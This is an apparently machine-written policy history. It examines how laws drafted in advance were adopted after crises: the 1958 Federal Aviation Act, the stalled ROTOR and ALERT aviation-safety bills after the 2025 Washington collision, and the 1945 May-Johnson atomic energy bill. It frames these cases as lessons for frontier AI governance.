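# Laws Drafted Before the Crisis: Aviation, Nuclear Power, Finance and Medicines, and What They Suggest for Frontier AI

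## How a crisis opens the way for a law that is already written

Many of the laws that govern aircraft, nuclear reactors, banks and medicines were passed after an accident or a financial collapse. Legislatures that had ignored or refused such rules for years then adopted them, sometimes within weeks. Hardly anyone can write a sound statute for a technical industry that quickly. One explanation is that an agency, a legislator, a profession or a campaign group had written most of the text before the event. On this account, a crisis changes who will vote for a bill much more than it changes what the bill contains. This can be tested by checking whether the text that becomes law after a crisis is usually one that somebody had already drafted.

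The economist Milton Friedman gave the idea its best-known wording when he wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), a post on a website about economic sociology, traces the sentence to the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, his 1962 defence of free markets. Friedman thought the basic function of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until politics changed. His opponents also take the mechanism seriously, including the writer Naomi Klein, whom the post cites for an account of how crises help to bring in the policies Friedman favoured.

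Friedman claimed that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that the ideas available at the time determine what that change will be. The first claim is probably too strong, since legislatures also pass important laws in quiet years, but the second does not depend on it. The second claim is imprecise, though, because an "idea" may be a slogan, a committee report or two hundred pages of statutory language. The narrower term "prepared draft" here means a bill, treaty text or detailed plan that existed in writing before the shock that led to its adoption (or, if it was not adopted, before the shock that gave it a chance of adoption).

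Eight cases can be used to test the claim: the US aviation act of 1958, the contest over atomic energy legislation that began in 1945, the two treaties that followed the Chernobyl accident, the US banking laws of 1933, the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting law of 2002, the bank rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act after the crash of 2008, and the US medicines laws of 1938 and 1962. They include a ready draft that lost, because successes alone would prove little. The same question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

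### Three streams and a window

The standard theory of why a proposal is taken up at a particular time comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon's study of the US federal government. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations by Cohen, March and Olsen, which treats problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision as independent things that combine unpredictably (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). He applied this idea to legislation, arguing that three processes, which he called streams, run at the same time and mostly independently. He rejected the view that a government follows an orderly sequence of noticing a problem, asking its officials for options and picking the best one.

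In the problem stream, some conditions come to be seen as problems that government should solve. Policymakers give serious attention to only a small part of the many issues they could address, and which issues they attend to depends partly on how people describe them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, give the example of tobacco. Over five decades, it was described as a popular product that brought jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal good, and as part of a public health epidemic. Each description implied a different government response, or none.

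Drafts come from the policy stream, where researchers, congressional staff, budget offices, academics and analysts at interest groups circulate papers, testify at hearings, push bills and revise one another's proposals. Kingdon called the result a "policy primeval soup" and the process of revision "softening". A proposal that comes through it has usually met several conditions: it is technically feasible, it fits the specialists' values, its cost is tolerable, the public would accept it, and elected officials might plausibly agree to it. Technical feasibility can vary a good deal between neighbouring industries. Zahariadis found that it was less of an obstacle to privatisation in British telecommunications than on the railways.

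The politics stream consists of the national mood, elections, pressure from interest groups and the balance of parties in the government and legislature. It supplies the motive to act. Even a sound proposal for a well-known problem may not become law until a new majority arrives or the sitting one changes its mind.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a workable solution and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. In Kingdon's account, the central actors in these periods are policy entrepreneurs, people or groups that keep a proposal ready and promote it when a window opens. He wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They prepare early because public attention can shift in days, while a serious solution takes years to develop. Anyone who starts drafting when the problem reaches the front pages will usually finish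 after attention has moved elsewhere. Cairney and Zahariadis note that most windows close before anyone uses them.

The same paper takes another point from Kingdon, that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, a draft can help keep a crisis on the agenda as well as benefit from it, because a minister or committee chair with a bill in hand has something to hold hearings about. The draft may then influence whether a legislature acts at all, as well as the wording of what it passes.

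Kingdon wrote mainly about how subjects reach the agenda rather than how they become law. Later scholars divided the process in two. In the version Herweg and colleagues proposed in 2015, as summarised by Signé, a problem is first joined to a solution in an "agenda window", which produces a worked-out proposal. In the "decision window" that follows, the proposal's backers have to find a majority and get past everyone who holds a veto. Øvald revised this in 2024, with evidence that the first window produces only a commitment to act and that coalition builders still bargain over the content. If Herweg and colleagues are right, a draft that is complete on the day of the shock should pass largely intact or fail. Even a finished draft is only a starting point for bargaining if Øvald is right, and the law should differ from it where some party had the power to insist on changes.

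The theory may also fit too many cases. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its purpose as explaining policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way, which is true nearly everywhere. Such wide use is weak evidence for the theory. No law passes without a problem, a solution and some political will, so an analyst can almost always show afterwards that the three came together. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether the streams can become more than a flexible metaphor. Kingdon's framework is most useful here as a list of places to look, and it does not establish that the drafts found there made the difference.

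### Focusing events and the groups that use them

Kingdon wrote about events that push an issue to the front, and Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, later studied them systematically. In all the cases here, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The reference article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that such events are rare and can reveal future harms as well as present ones. Writers on AI use the related term "warning shot" for an incident that reveals a larger future danger without itself being a catastrophe, and such an incident is a focusing event only if enough people notice it.

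Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Public shock alone does not predict what follows such events. An organised group must also be ready to use them. According to Signé's summary of the findings, it also matters whether the public was already interested in the field and whether the event's causes and harms were clear. Every side can use an accident to support its own case if the cause is disputed, but an obvious cause favours whoever has been warning about it.

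In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some trying to expand the issue and others to contain it. An industry that expects new rules after an accident can organise as quickly as the people who want them, and it may have a draft law of its own.

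After Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, many people blamed the failures of the response on the division of powers between Washington and the states. Thomas A. Birkland and a co-author found in a 2008 article, summarised on Birkland's Scholars Strategy Network page, that this division and the design of policy explained some of the failures. A larger part stemmed from the response to September 11, 2001. The national focus on "homeland security" had reduced attention to natural hazards and eroded the government's capacity to manage disasters. One focusing event had thus displaced the concerns raised by earlier ones. This was a single case, and it concerned agencies more than statutes, but it helps explain why advocates feel they must hurry after a disaster, since the next event may draw attention to a different problem.

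A crisis does not automatically change policy, even when it opens a window of opportunity. *The World Changed Today* (Birkland, 2004) cites this finding from earlier research in response to the common remark that the September 11 attacks had "changed everything". Policy did change quickly in aviation security, where much of the debate predated the attacks. Many of the measures had already come before officials and legislators after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996. Birkland's book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) builds on this pattern and proposes that policy learning after a disaster relies on experience accumulated from prior events. A law drafted before a crisis may therefore be the product of an earlier accident that did not lead to a law.

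### Four questions for each case

Drafts differ in how old and how complete they were when the crisis came. Age is easier to establish, though a text that was rewritten every year has no single date. Completeness ranges from a plan that states what a new agency should do to a bill with definitions, penalties and a budget. This difference matters because a legislature can vote on a bill at once, while someone must first turn a plan into a bill.

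It matters whether a draft law had cross-faction endorsement, meaning support for the same text from factions that usually oppose each other. A faction is any party, agency, industry or profession able to stop or rewrite the law. Cross-faction endorsement is a stricter test than general agreement that something must change, since nearly everyone says that after a disaster. It also matters whether a rival draft, meaning a competing text on the same subject, was available at the same time. Two ready drafts can block each other, or the stronger faction can pick the one it prefers, so having a draft ready does not by itself determine the outcome.

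Time to enactment is the number of days from a named shock to the law's signature or adoption. The shock must be named because a banking crisis, unlike a plane crash, may have half a dozen plausible starting dates, and the choice among them can change the result by months. A short interval does not prove that a draft already existed, since officials can write a brief emergency measure over a weekend, and a government with a large majority can pass a clumsy law nearly as fast as a good one.

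The last question is what legislators kept from the draft, what they dropped, and what they added. A provision counts as added in the crisis if it is in the final law, was in no earlier draft, and was written in response to the event. These provisions are the best evidence of how far the crisis itself shaped the law. One important kind is the sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and so lets hesitant members vote for a text they have had little time to study.

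### Why resemblance does not prove influence

A case can score well on all four questions and still leave open whether the draft mattered. That depends on what would probably have happened without it. The legislature might have adopted much the same rules a few months later, taken up a rival draft, written something narrower that dealt only with the accident in the news, or done nothing before attention moved on. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so the answer is always a judgement. But it can rest on evidence about which other texts were in circulation, what legislators demanded in the first days before anyone showed them the draft, and whether the officials who wrote the final bill had worked from it.

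It can be hard to tell whether a draft influenced a later law that resembles it. In an invented example, a maritime institute publishes a draft ferry law that requires a passenger limit for every vessel, a life jacket for every passenger and a yearly inspection. Parliament ignores it. Three years later an overloaded ferry sinks with too few life jackets on board, and within forty days parliament passes a law containing all three rules. The institute claims credit, and anyone comparing the two texts would agree. But the civil servants who wrote the bill never read the institute's draft. They copied a neighbouring country's ferry code, from which the institute had also taken its rules. The sinking alone would have suggested the passenger limit and the life jacket rule. Without the draft, parliament would have passed nearly the same law at nearly the same time.

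Now suppose the institute's draft and the statute both exempt boats with fewer than 37 seats, a figure that the institute's staff took from a survey of local operators and that appears in no foreign code. Somebody at the ministry almost certainly used the draft, but the shared figure shows only where that one clause came from. Without the draft, the ministry would still have had a law to propose, based on the neighbour's code and with a different exemption. The draft would have mattered far more if there had been no foreign code and the only alternative had been a text from the ferry companies, with voluntary inspections and no passenger limit.

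## Aviation: the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and the 2025 collision near Washington

In August 1958 the Federal Aviation Act put control of civil and military air traffic under a single new body, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration). Three mid-air collisions since June 1956 had killed 189 people, and President Dwight Eisenhower signed the act 95 days after the last one. The study behind the act had begun before the first collision. The study's influence is unusually easy to establish because Congress had cited it by name in a statute a year earlier.

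### A plan begun before the first collision

No single body controlled American airspace in the early 1950s. The Civil Aeronautics Board made the economic and safety rules for civil flying, while the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a branch of the Commerce Department, enforced the safety rules and ran civil air traffic control. The Air Force, Army and Navy each ran their own systems. President Truman had set up a committee to coordinate them all, but infighting hampered it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, a history based on archive documents, quotes one member, the Air Force general Elwood "Pete" Quesada, who called the committee an "abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest". Quesada later became the first head of the FAA.

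Jet aircraft were about to make this arrangement more dangerous. Boeing flew the prototype of its first jet airliner in July 1954. In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's advisory committee on government organisation, complained to his brother Laurence, the major stockholder in Eastern Airlines, that nobody had taken a good look at the country's future air transport problems. Nelson's committee then set up a small study group under William Barclay Harding of the investment bank Smith Barney, and Laurence's adviser Najeeb Halaby joined it. Harding's report of December 1955 recommended a much larger study, led by a person of national reputation with the president's authority behind him, but did not include a design for a new agency.

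In February 1956 Eisenhower gave that job to Edward "Ted" Curtis, a vice-president of Eastman Kodak and retired major general who had served under him in the war. That spring Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, held hearings on the charge that the Commerce Department had neglected its aviation branch, according to an FAA chronology (2022).

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Investigators concluded that better air traffic control would almost certainly have prevented the accident. Curtis had not finished his work, but in early April 1957 he issued an interim report so that Congress could act that year. He proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to mediate between the Commerce and Defense Departments and develop a control system for civil and military traffic, and he supplied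 a draft bill to create it. The Cabinet approved the report two days after he submitted it, and Congress had it six days later. The Senate passed the bill in June and the House in late July. Eisenhower signed the Airways Modernization Act on 14 August 1957. The Eno Center for Transportation describes it as "almost word for word" the draft that Curtis recommended.

Few statutes follow a draft so closely, but the Act created only a temporary research body, so no department had much to lose. Curtis also wrote the draft nine months after the Grand Canyon collision. It was a quick response to the collision, from a study already under way, rather than a draft prepared beforehand.

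Curtis submitted his final report in May 1957, before the collisions of 1958. It consisted of a 39-page summary and longer technical volumes. In the summary, he forecast that take-offs and landings would rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975. He wrote that, apart from radar around the major airports, the control system was much the same as the one devised two decades earlier for the DC-3, which cruised at about 160 miles per hour. He recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency that would manage the airspace for civil and military users, write the safety rules and investigate accidents. The plan was detailed, but it still had to be drafted as a bill.

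Congress committed itself to that plan before it had seen a bill. The Airways Modernization Act included a "sense of Congress" clause, a formal statement of opinion, calling for a reorganisation programme by 15 January 1959, "following the objectives and conclusions of the Curtis report". Eisenhower quoted the clause in full in his *Special Message to the Congress* (1958). The Act also set the temporary board to expire in 1960. Quesada took over from Curtis in July 1957 to carry out the plan.

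### The summer of 1958

On 21 April 1958 an Air Force fighter and an airliner collided near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May a military training jet hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. The next day, according to the reference article *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, Monroney introduced a Senate bill to create a new aviation agency, and Oren Harris, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the House commerce committee, introduced one in the House.

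Some of the text must have existed before the Maryland collision, because nobody writes a bill of that scope overnight, but it is less clear how much older it was. TIME's *The Bird Watcher*, a profile of Quesada, credits Monroney with taking the Curtis report through his committee and getting legislation moving before either collision. After the collisions, according to the profile, he and his staff analysed the existing aviation laws, "scrapped them all and began over again". Much of the statutory wording may therefore have been only weeks old, even though the plan was a year old.

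The Senate subcommittee wanted to hear Quesada and other officials on 2 and 3 June, but the administration was not ready and asked for two more weeks. On 3 June Eisenhower and Quesada met the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, and the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, to make sure that both departments would accept the loss of jurisdiction. Quesada told the Cabinet on 6 June that Monroney's bill could serve the president's purposes if Congress changed about six things, and Weeks and Quarles both spoke in favour. Eisenhower sent his message to Congress on 13 June. Three days later Quesada gave the subcommittee a long list of amendments from going through the Senate bill line by line.

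The Senate committee rewrote the bill on 24 and 25 June, and the Eno Center for Transportation judges that the changes were largely what the White House wanted. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 14 July, five days after the committee filed its report. The House passed its version on 4 August, also by voice vote, and a conference committee settled the differences by 11 August. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, 124 days after the Las Vegas collision.

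Quesada mainly demanded that the agency report to the president and not to Congress, and that military officers help run it. He seems to have got most of what he wanted on the military's role, but less on who would control the agency. The word "independent" appears in the stated purpose of Monroney's bill, as the FAA quotes it, but not in the long title of the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*. Yet Congress still described one of the Act's two major purposes as creating an agency free from the executive department's control and directly responsible to Congress.

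Eisenhower also disagreed with Curtis about who should investigate accidents. Curtis had wanted the new agency to do it, which would have meant judging its own controllers. In his message, Eisenhower proposed that the agency collect the facts and that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not run air traffic, determine the probable cause.

The Commerce Department lost its whole aviation branch, and Weeks had a weak case for keeping it. Monroney's hearings had aired the charge of neglect two years earlier. The FAA's *MMAC Celebrates 75 Years* records that the board of the Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, had passed a resolution in favour of an independent agency. By June 1958 the president had also backed one, so Weeks could not resist further without opposing him.

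The Defense Department was in a stronger position, and Eisenhower offered it terms. He asked Congress to let military personnel hold positions of authority in the agency and to require its head to provide for their participation. The agency's authority over the airspace would not apply in a military emergency or in cases of urgent military necessity. Defence functions would transfer to the agency only where this did not impair national defence, and at a pace that allowed for adequate arrangements. The military had already given up something smaller. Since 1957 the temporary board, chaired by Quesada, had taken over nearly all research on air traffic control, except for facilities peculiar to the armed forces. Quesada had been a general, but the law required a civilian head, so he had to resign his Air Force commission before he could lead the agency.

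### Whether the collisions caused the law

Eisenhower answered this himself in his message of 13 June. He had planned to send his recommendations early in the next session of Congress, but the Maryland collision persuaded him that the matter could not wait. His account is good evidence because he had little reason to understate the effect of a disaster while asking for urgent action. The deadline in the 1957 Act also supports his account.

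By a rough estimate, the collisions brought the law forward by between eight months and two years. The 1958 bill took 94 days from introduction to signature. If Congress had received a bill in mid-January 1959 and worked at the same speed, the law would have passed in April 1959, about eight months later than it did. Without new collisions Congress would probably have been slower, but the expiry of the temporary board in 1960 would have forced it to decide. According to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, the agency began work on 31 December 1958, two weeks before the date by which Congress had asked to see a proposal.

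Gelder (1959), in *Air Law*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, gave the accidents more weight, arguing that it had taken several major air tragedies to awaken Congress to the need for immediate action. That is fair if those tragedies include the Grand Canyon collision. Without it, Curtis might not have issued an interim report, and there might have been no Act of 1957 to set a deadline. The argument is less convincing for 1958, because Congress had already endorsed the plan in law.

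The fate of another part of the Curtis report, though, suggests that a deadline and a president's support were not enough to guarantee action. Curtis had also argued that airway users should pay more of the cost through higher taxes on aviation fuel. Eisenhower included the idea in three budgets, but Congress did not act on it. Congress finally raised aviation taxes and set up a trust fund for them in 1970, 13 years after the report. The comparison is imperfect, because a tax has obvious payers and this one became tied to highway financing. Still, the same author and the same president backed both proposals, and two collisions added pressure only for the agency.

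The collisions seem to have determined when the law passed and who wrote its first version. Had the administration kept to its timetable, Quesada would have drafted a bill and Congress would have amended it. Instead, he had to amend Monroney's. The collisions had much less effect on the law's central idea. We can only guess what they would have led to without a plan, but the first official response is some evidence. Three days after the Maryland collision, the military services announced that they would voluntarily curtail certain kinds of flying. Limits of that sort, perhaps written into law, would have been a far more likely result than a new agency that took over the functions of two departments.

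### The collision near Washington in 2025

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. As in 1958, a military aircraft was on a training flight in airspace full of civil traffic. This time the Federal Aviation Administration was already in charge of that airspace, and accident investigators had spent years asking it for a specific piece of equipment.

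The equipment is part of a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out determines its position by satellite and broadcasts its position, altitude and speed about once a second. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show its pilots where nearby aircraft are. FAA rules already required ADS-B Out in most busy airspace but did not require ADS-B In anywhere. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not make them. It had called for an ADS-B In requirement since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, says its campaign began more than 20 years ago.

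Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères* reports that the NTSB estimated ADS-B could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it. The jet's collision warning system worked properly, but its built-in altitude limits prevented it from telling the pilots how to manoeuvre. ADS-B In depends on the other aircraft transmitting, and the helicopter was not transmitting. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), the Army's investigation blamed this partly on an equipment failure and noted that the crew had permission to fly without transmitting. That permission rested on a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon, which exempted certain military aircraft because anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow the signal. Congress had written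 the exemption into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. A law that required only ADS-B In on airliners would still have allowed the exempt military aircraft to fly without transmitting.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced a bill in June 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in July. In October they agreed on a joint text, set out in the committee's *Sens. Cruz, Cantwell Announce Agreement on ROTOR Act Ahead of Committee Markup*. It kept the name of Cruz's bill and included key parts of Cantwell's. Operators would have to fit ADS-B In by the end of 2031, with cheaper portable receivers allowed on light private aircraft. The bill would also repeal the military exemption and let the FAA excuse only "sensitive government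 missions". *Senate Panel OKs ROTOR Act with ADS-B In Mandate* (Lynch, 2025) reported that Cruz told the committee the bill would not be happening without the victims' families. The committee approved it unanimously, and in December the full Senate did the same. The Pentagon endorsed it that month.

The House voted on 24 February 2026. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support a day earlier, saying that the Senate's version left out several updates the two sides had discussed. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* quotes the Pentagon's warning of "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". House leaders had brought the bill up under a fast-track procedure that requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. The bill fell one vote short, with 264 in favour and 133 against. Almost all Democrats supported it, while Republicans split 77 to 132. The bill would have passed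 under the ordinary rules, so the choice of procedure contributed to its defeat as much as the Pentagon's opposition did.

By then the House had its own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, sponsored by the senior Republicans and Democrats on the House transportation and armed services committees. Under this bill, the FAA would set the equipment standards, with a deadline no later than the end of 2031, and owners could comply with portable receivers. Military aircraft other than fighters, bombers, drones and special mission aircraft would also have to carry collision-prevention technology by 2031, and the Transportation and Defense Departments would settle the details by agreement. The NTSB said in February that the bill fell short of its 50 recommendations. After House members amended the bill, the board said that the required actions would meet the recommendations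 once completed. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

Groups outside Congress disagreed over which aircraft would have to install which equipment. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which speaks for private pilots, liked the ALERT Act because it allowed portable units and restricted the use of ADS-B data for other purposes. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reported that the Air Line Pilots Association would not support the bill without a full ADS-B In suite on commercial aircraft. The victims' families objected that the bill relied on technology not yet ready for installation, which would lead operators to ask for waivers and put Congress under pressure to delay. Cruz and Cantwell also opposed it, and the two chambers spent the summer negotiating.

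In October the Army published its investigation, which recommended ADS-B In for flights in heavy urban environments and ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest airports. The recommendations weakened the case for a broad military exemption, although they did not bind the Pentagon. On 17 November Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle with the leaders of the House transportation committee. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Remarks at Families of Flight 5342* (2026), Cantwell said the agreement covered ADS-B In, ADS-B Out, helicopter routes and fees, but that there was no agreement on the military provisions. There was still none at the start of December, 671 days after the collision. At that point the Army told lawmakers that it would postpone its plan to resume training flights near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights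 Near DCA*.

### Why a ready recommendation stalled

The contrast in speed depends partly on the starting date. The Federal Aviation Act was signed 784 days after the Grand Canyon collision, and a compromise signed by the end of 2026 would take less time than that, counted from the Washington collision. But Congress passed an important law during those 784 days, the Act of 1957, and acted quickly after the collisions of 1958. After the Washington collision, a bill took more than ten months to pass even one chamber.

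One reason is that the NTSB had made a recommendation but had not drafted legislation. Telling the FAA to require ADS-B In does not settle whether a portable receiver is enough, who may grant waivers, or what happens to a military exemption that Congress enacted. The two bills differ on these points. Senators started writing their bill months after the collision, and the House sponsors then wrote another. In 1958, by contrast, Curtis's plan had been circulating for a year, Congress had endorsed its direction, and Quesada could tell the Cabinet within about two weeks which half-dozen points needed to change.

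The military's consent made a larger difference. Eisenhower, who had the standing of a former supreme commander, settled the Defense Department's position before any official testified, and it did not change afterward. The Pentagon endorsed the ROTOR Act in December 2025 but abandoned it in February 2026, on the eve of the House vote, and nobody with authority over the Pentagon had held it to its endorsement. In 1958 the services gave up some control in return for a share in running the new agency and an exception for emergencies. The ROTOR Act would take away an exemption they already had, leave the FAA to judge their requests for exceptions, and offer them little in exchange. Military opposition might have been less decisive if the bill had needed only a simple majority in the House, so the military's consent does not explain the whole difference.

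The difference between Congress's responses to the 1958 and 2025 collisions probably has more to do with a second fatal accident than with the FAA's own safety measures. In 1958, the collision over Maryland came only 29 days after the one near Las Vegas, whereas no comparable accident followed the one in Washington. After the Washington collision, the FAA restricted helicopters near the airport, cut hourly arrivals from 36 to 26 before raising them to 30, and in May 2026 said it had stopped relying on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and airliners apart near congested airports, as UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports. But the military services also cut back their flying in May 1958, and Congress still legislated within three months.

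The rival draft also let members of Congress vote for safety while opposing the Senate's version. In 1958, by contrast, Monroney and Harris introduced bills for a new agency on the same day, and the White House chose to amend the Senate's bill rather than compete with it. The ROTOR Act passed the Senate unanimously and the ALERT Act passed the House with ten votes against, so each had support from both parties in one chamber and serious opponents in the other. After the NTSB approved the amended ALERT Act, the House could cite the investigators too, which made the choice harder to settle by appeal to experts. If Congress adjourns in early January 2027 without a compromise, both bills lapse and their sponsors would have to start again.

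## Nuclear energy: the War Department bill of 1945 that lost

In July 1945, while atomic energy was still a military secret, the War Department had nearly finished drafting a bill to control it. President Harry Truman urged Congress to act on the bill that October, and leaders of the wartime atomic programme testified in its favour. Truman had abandoned it by the end of November. The law he signed on 1 August 1946 came from a different bill, which Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced after Truman had abandoned the first.

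The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later, and the public learned of the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that had built them. The bombings were a focusing event, but the officials who prepared the bill had known they were coming. They also differed from an accident such as a mid-air collision, after which investigators can name a cause and propose a remedy. The technology had worked, and the dispute in 1945 was about who should control it.

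### A bill written in secret

By July 1944, Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, had written a proposal for domestic legislation with James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Irvin Stewart. In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee, a secret group that advised on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. A month later the committee asked one of its members, George Harrison, to prepare a bill. He gave the work to two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they made important changes to the research office's plans.

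Royall and Marbury wanted experts to run atomic energy with little political interference. Their draft would have created a commission of nine part-time members, four of them military officers. The commission could have acquired property, operated plants, conducted research, regulated every form of atomic energy and set its own security rules. The president would have had little control over it, because the commissioners had no fixed terms and his power to remove them was limited. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have run daily business, and four boards of technical specialists would have advised on military applications, industry, research and medicine.

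The committee reviewed this draft on 19 July, three days after the first test explosion and 18 days before Hiroshima. The minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) record objections that resurfaced in public that autumn. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall answered that the field was mainly military and that Congress would probably act sooner if the membership reflected this. Harrison suggested that the draft's military board might protect the armed forces well enough if the president could also hand them the whole field in wartime. Conant worried about the commission's sweeping powers over university research, and Bush thought the censorship clauses too broad. The members agreed that commissioners should receive a daily fee rather than a salary, which might expose the posts to political pressure. Two junior lawyers from the Manhattan Project then took the draft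 away to revise.

After Hiroshima, Royall and Marbury could consult more widely, and they approached the attorney general, the Army's chief lawyer and Bush's research office. The State Department objected that it was still seeking an international agreement. Accounts conflict on how far the rest of the government had approved the bill. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter in a history of the Manhattan Project, reports that the affected agencies agreed to it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* claims that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department cleared it before it reached Congress. Perhaps the agencies commented informally and nobody sought the usual clearance. Nearly all the known consultation took place inside the government.

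### The scientists' campaign

Truman asked Congress for legislation in a message on 3 October, 58 days after Hiroshima. Andrew May of Kentucky introduced the bill in the House the same day, and Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it in the Senate. The bill went to the House Military Affairs Committee, which May chaired, and he allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did Bush and Conant. They argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush and Conant had criticised the bill's military and secrecy provisions in July. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, though he had some misgivings.

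Many of the scientists who had worked under these men objected strongly. The bill allowed serving officers to be administrator and deputy administrator, and critics expected the Army to take one post and the Navy the other. Two full-time officers could easily dominate nine part-time commissioners. Breaches of secrecy carried up to ten years in prison. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, puts the maximum fine at $10,000, while *The May-Johnson Bill* gives $100,000. The prison term alone was enough to alarm scientists, whose profession depended on publishing. They also thought that military control would make international control of the bomb less likely.

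The Army had made it easier for these scientists to organise by gathering them in a few large laboratories. Researchers at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos compared views of the bill by letter, telegram and telephone. Los Alamos was the most divided, because many there were loyal to Oppenheimer. On 16 October one of its physicists, Willy Higinbotham, wrote to the Chicago group that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet". By the end of the month, as Garisto recounts, all four sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

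The campaign's first demand arose from the short hearing. Critics including the Manhattan Project scientists Edward Condon, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey called it a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". May then added a second day, 18 October, when Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified against the bill. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), is only 141 pages long. The scientists at Chicago also recruited Edward Levi, a law professor. The Nuclear Museum quotes his objection that the bill would amount to a judgement on how research could best be done. The campaign also won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation. These groups had no stake in nuclear physics, but they could understand a complaint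 about military control and a one-day hearing.

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held the bill up with a procedural manoeuvre. TIME's *Hold That Monster* reported that when May's committee sent the bill to the full House, it was a foregone conclusion that it would not pass in that form, so the National WWII Museum's account that it sailed through the House appears to be wrong. Meanwhile John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman an analysis criticising the bill for, among other faults, its lack of emphasis on research into peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

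The endorsements failed partly because they came from too narrow a group. Groves, Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer were eminent, but they had all led the wartime programme, and the bill would have continued much of its structure. The argument at Los Alamos showed that they could not speak for the scientists in the laboratories. Their best argument, the case for government control, was also of limited use because many opponents accepted such control too. Those opponents objected to the kind of government body that would exercise it, and the bill's own supporters had disagreed about that in July.

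### Who wrote the McMahon bill

Vandenberg had tried and failed to set up a joint committee of both houses to study atomic energy, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to create its own special committee and became its chairman. Its members spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics from scientists, with Condon as their adviser. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill, which provided for five full-time commissioners and made no exception to let serving officers join them.

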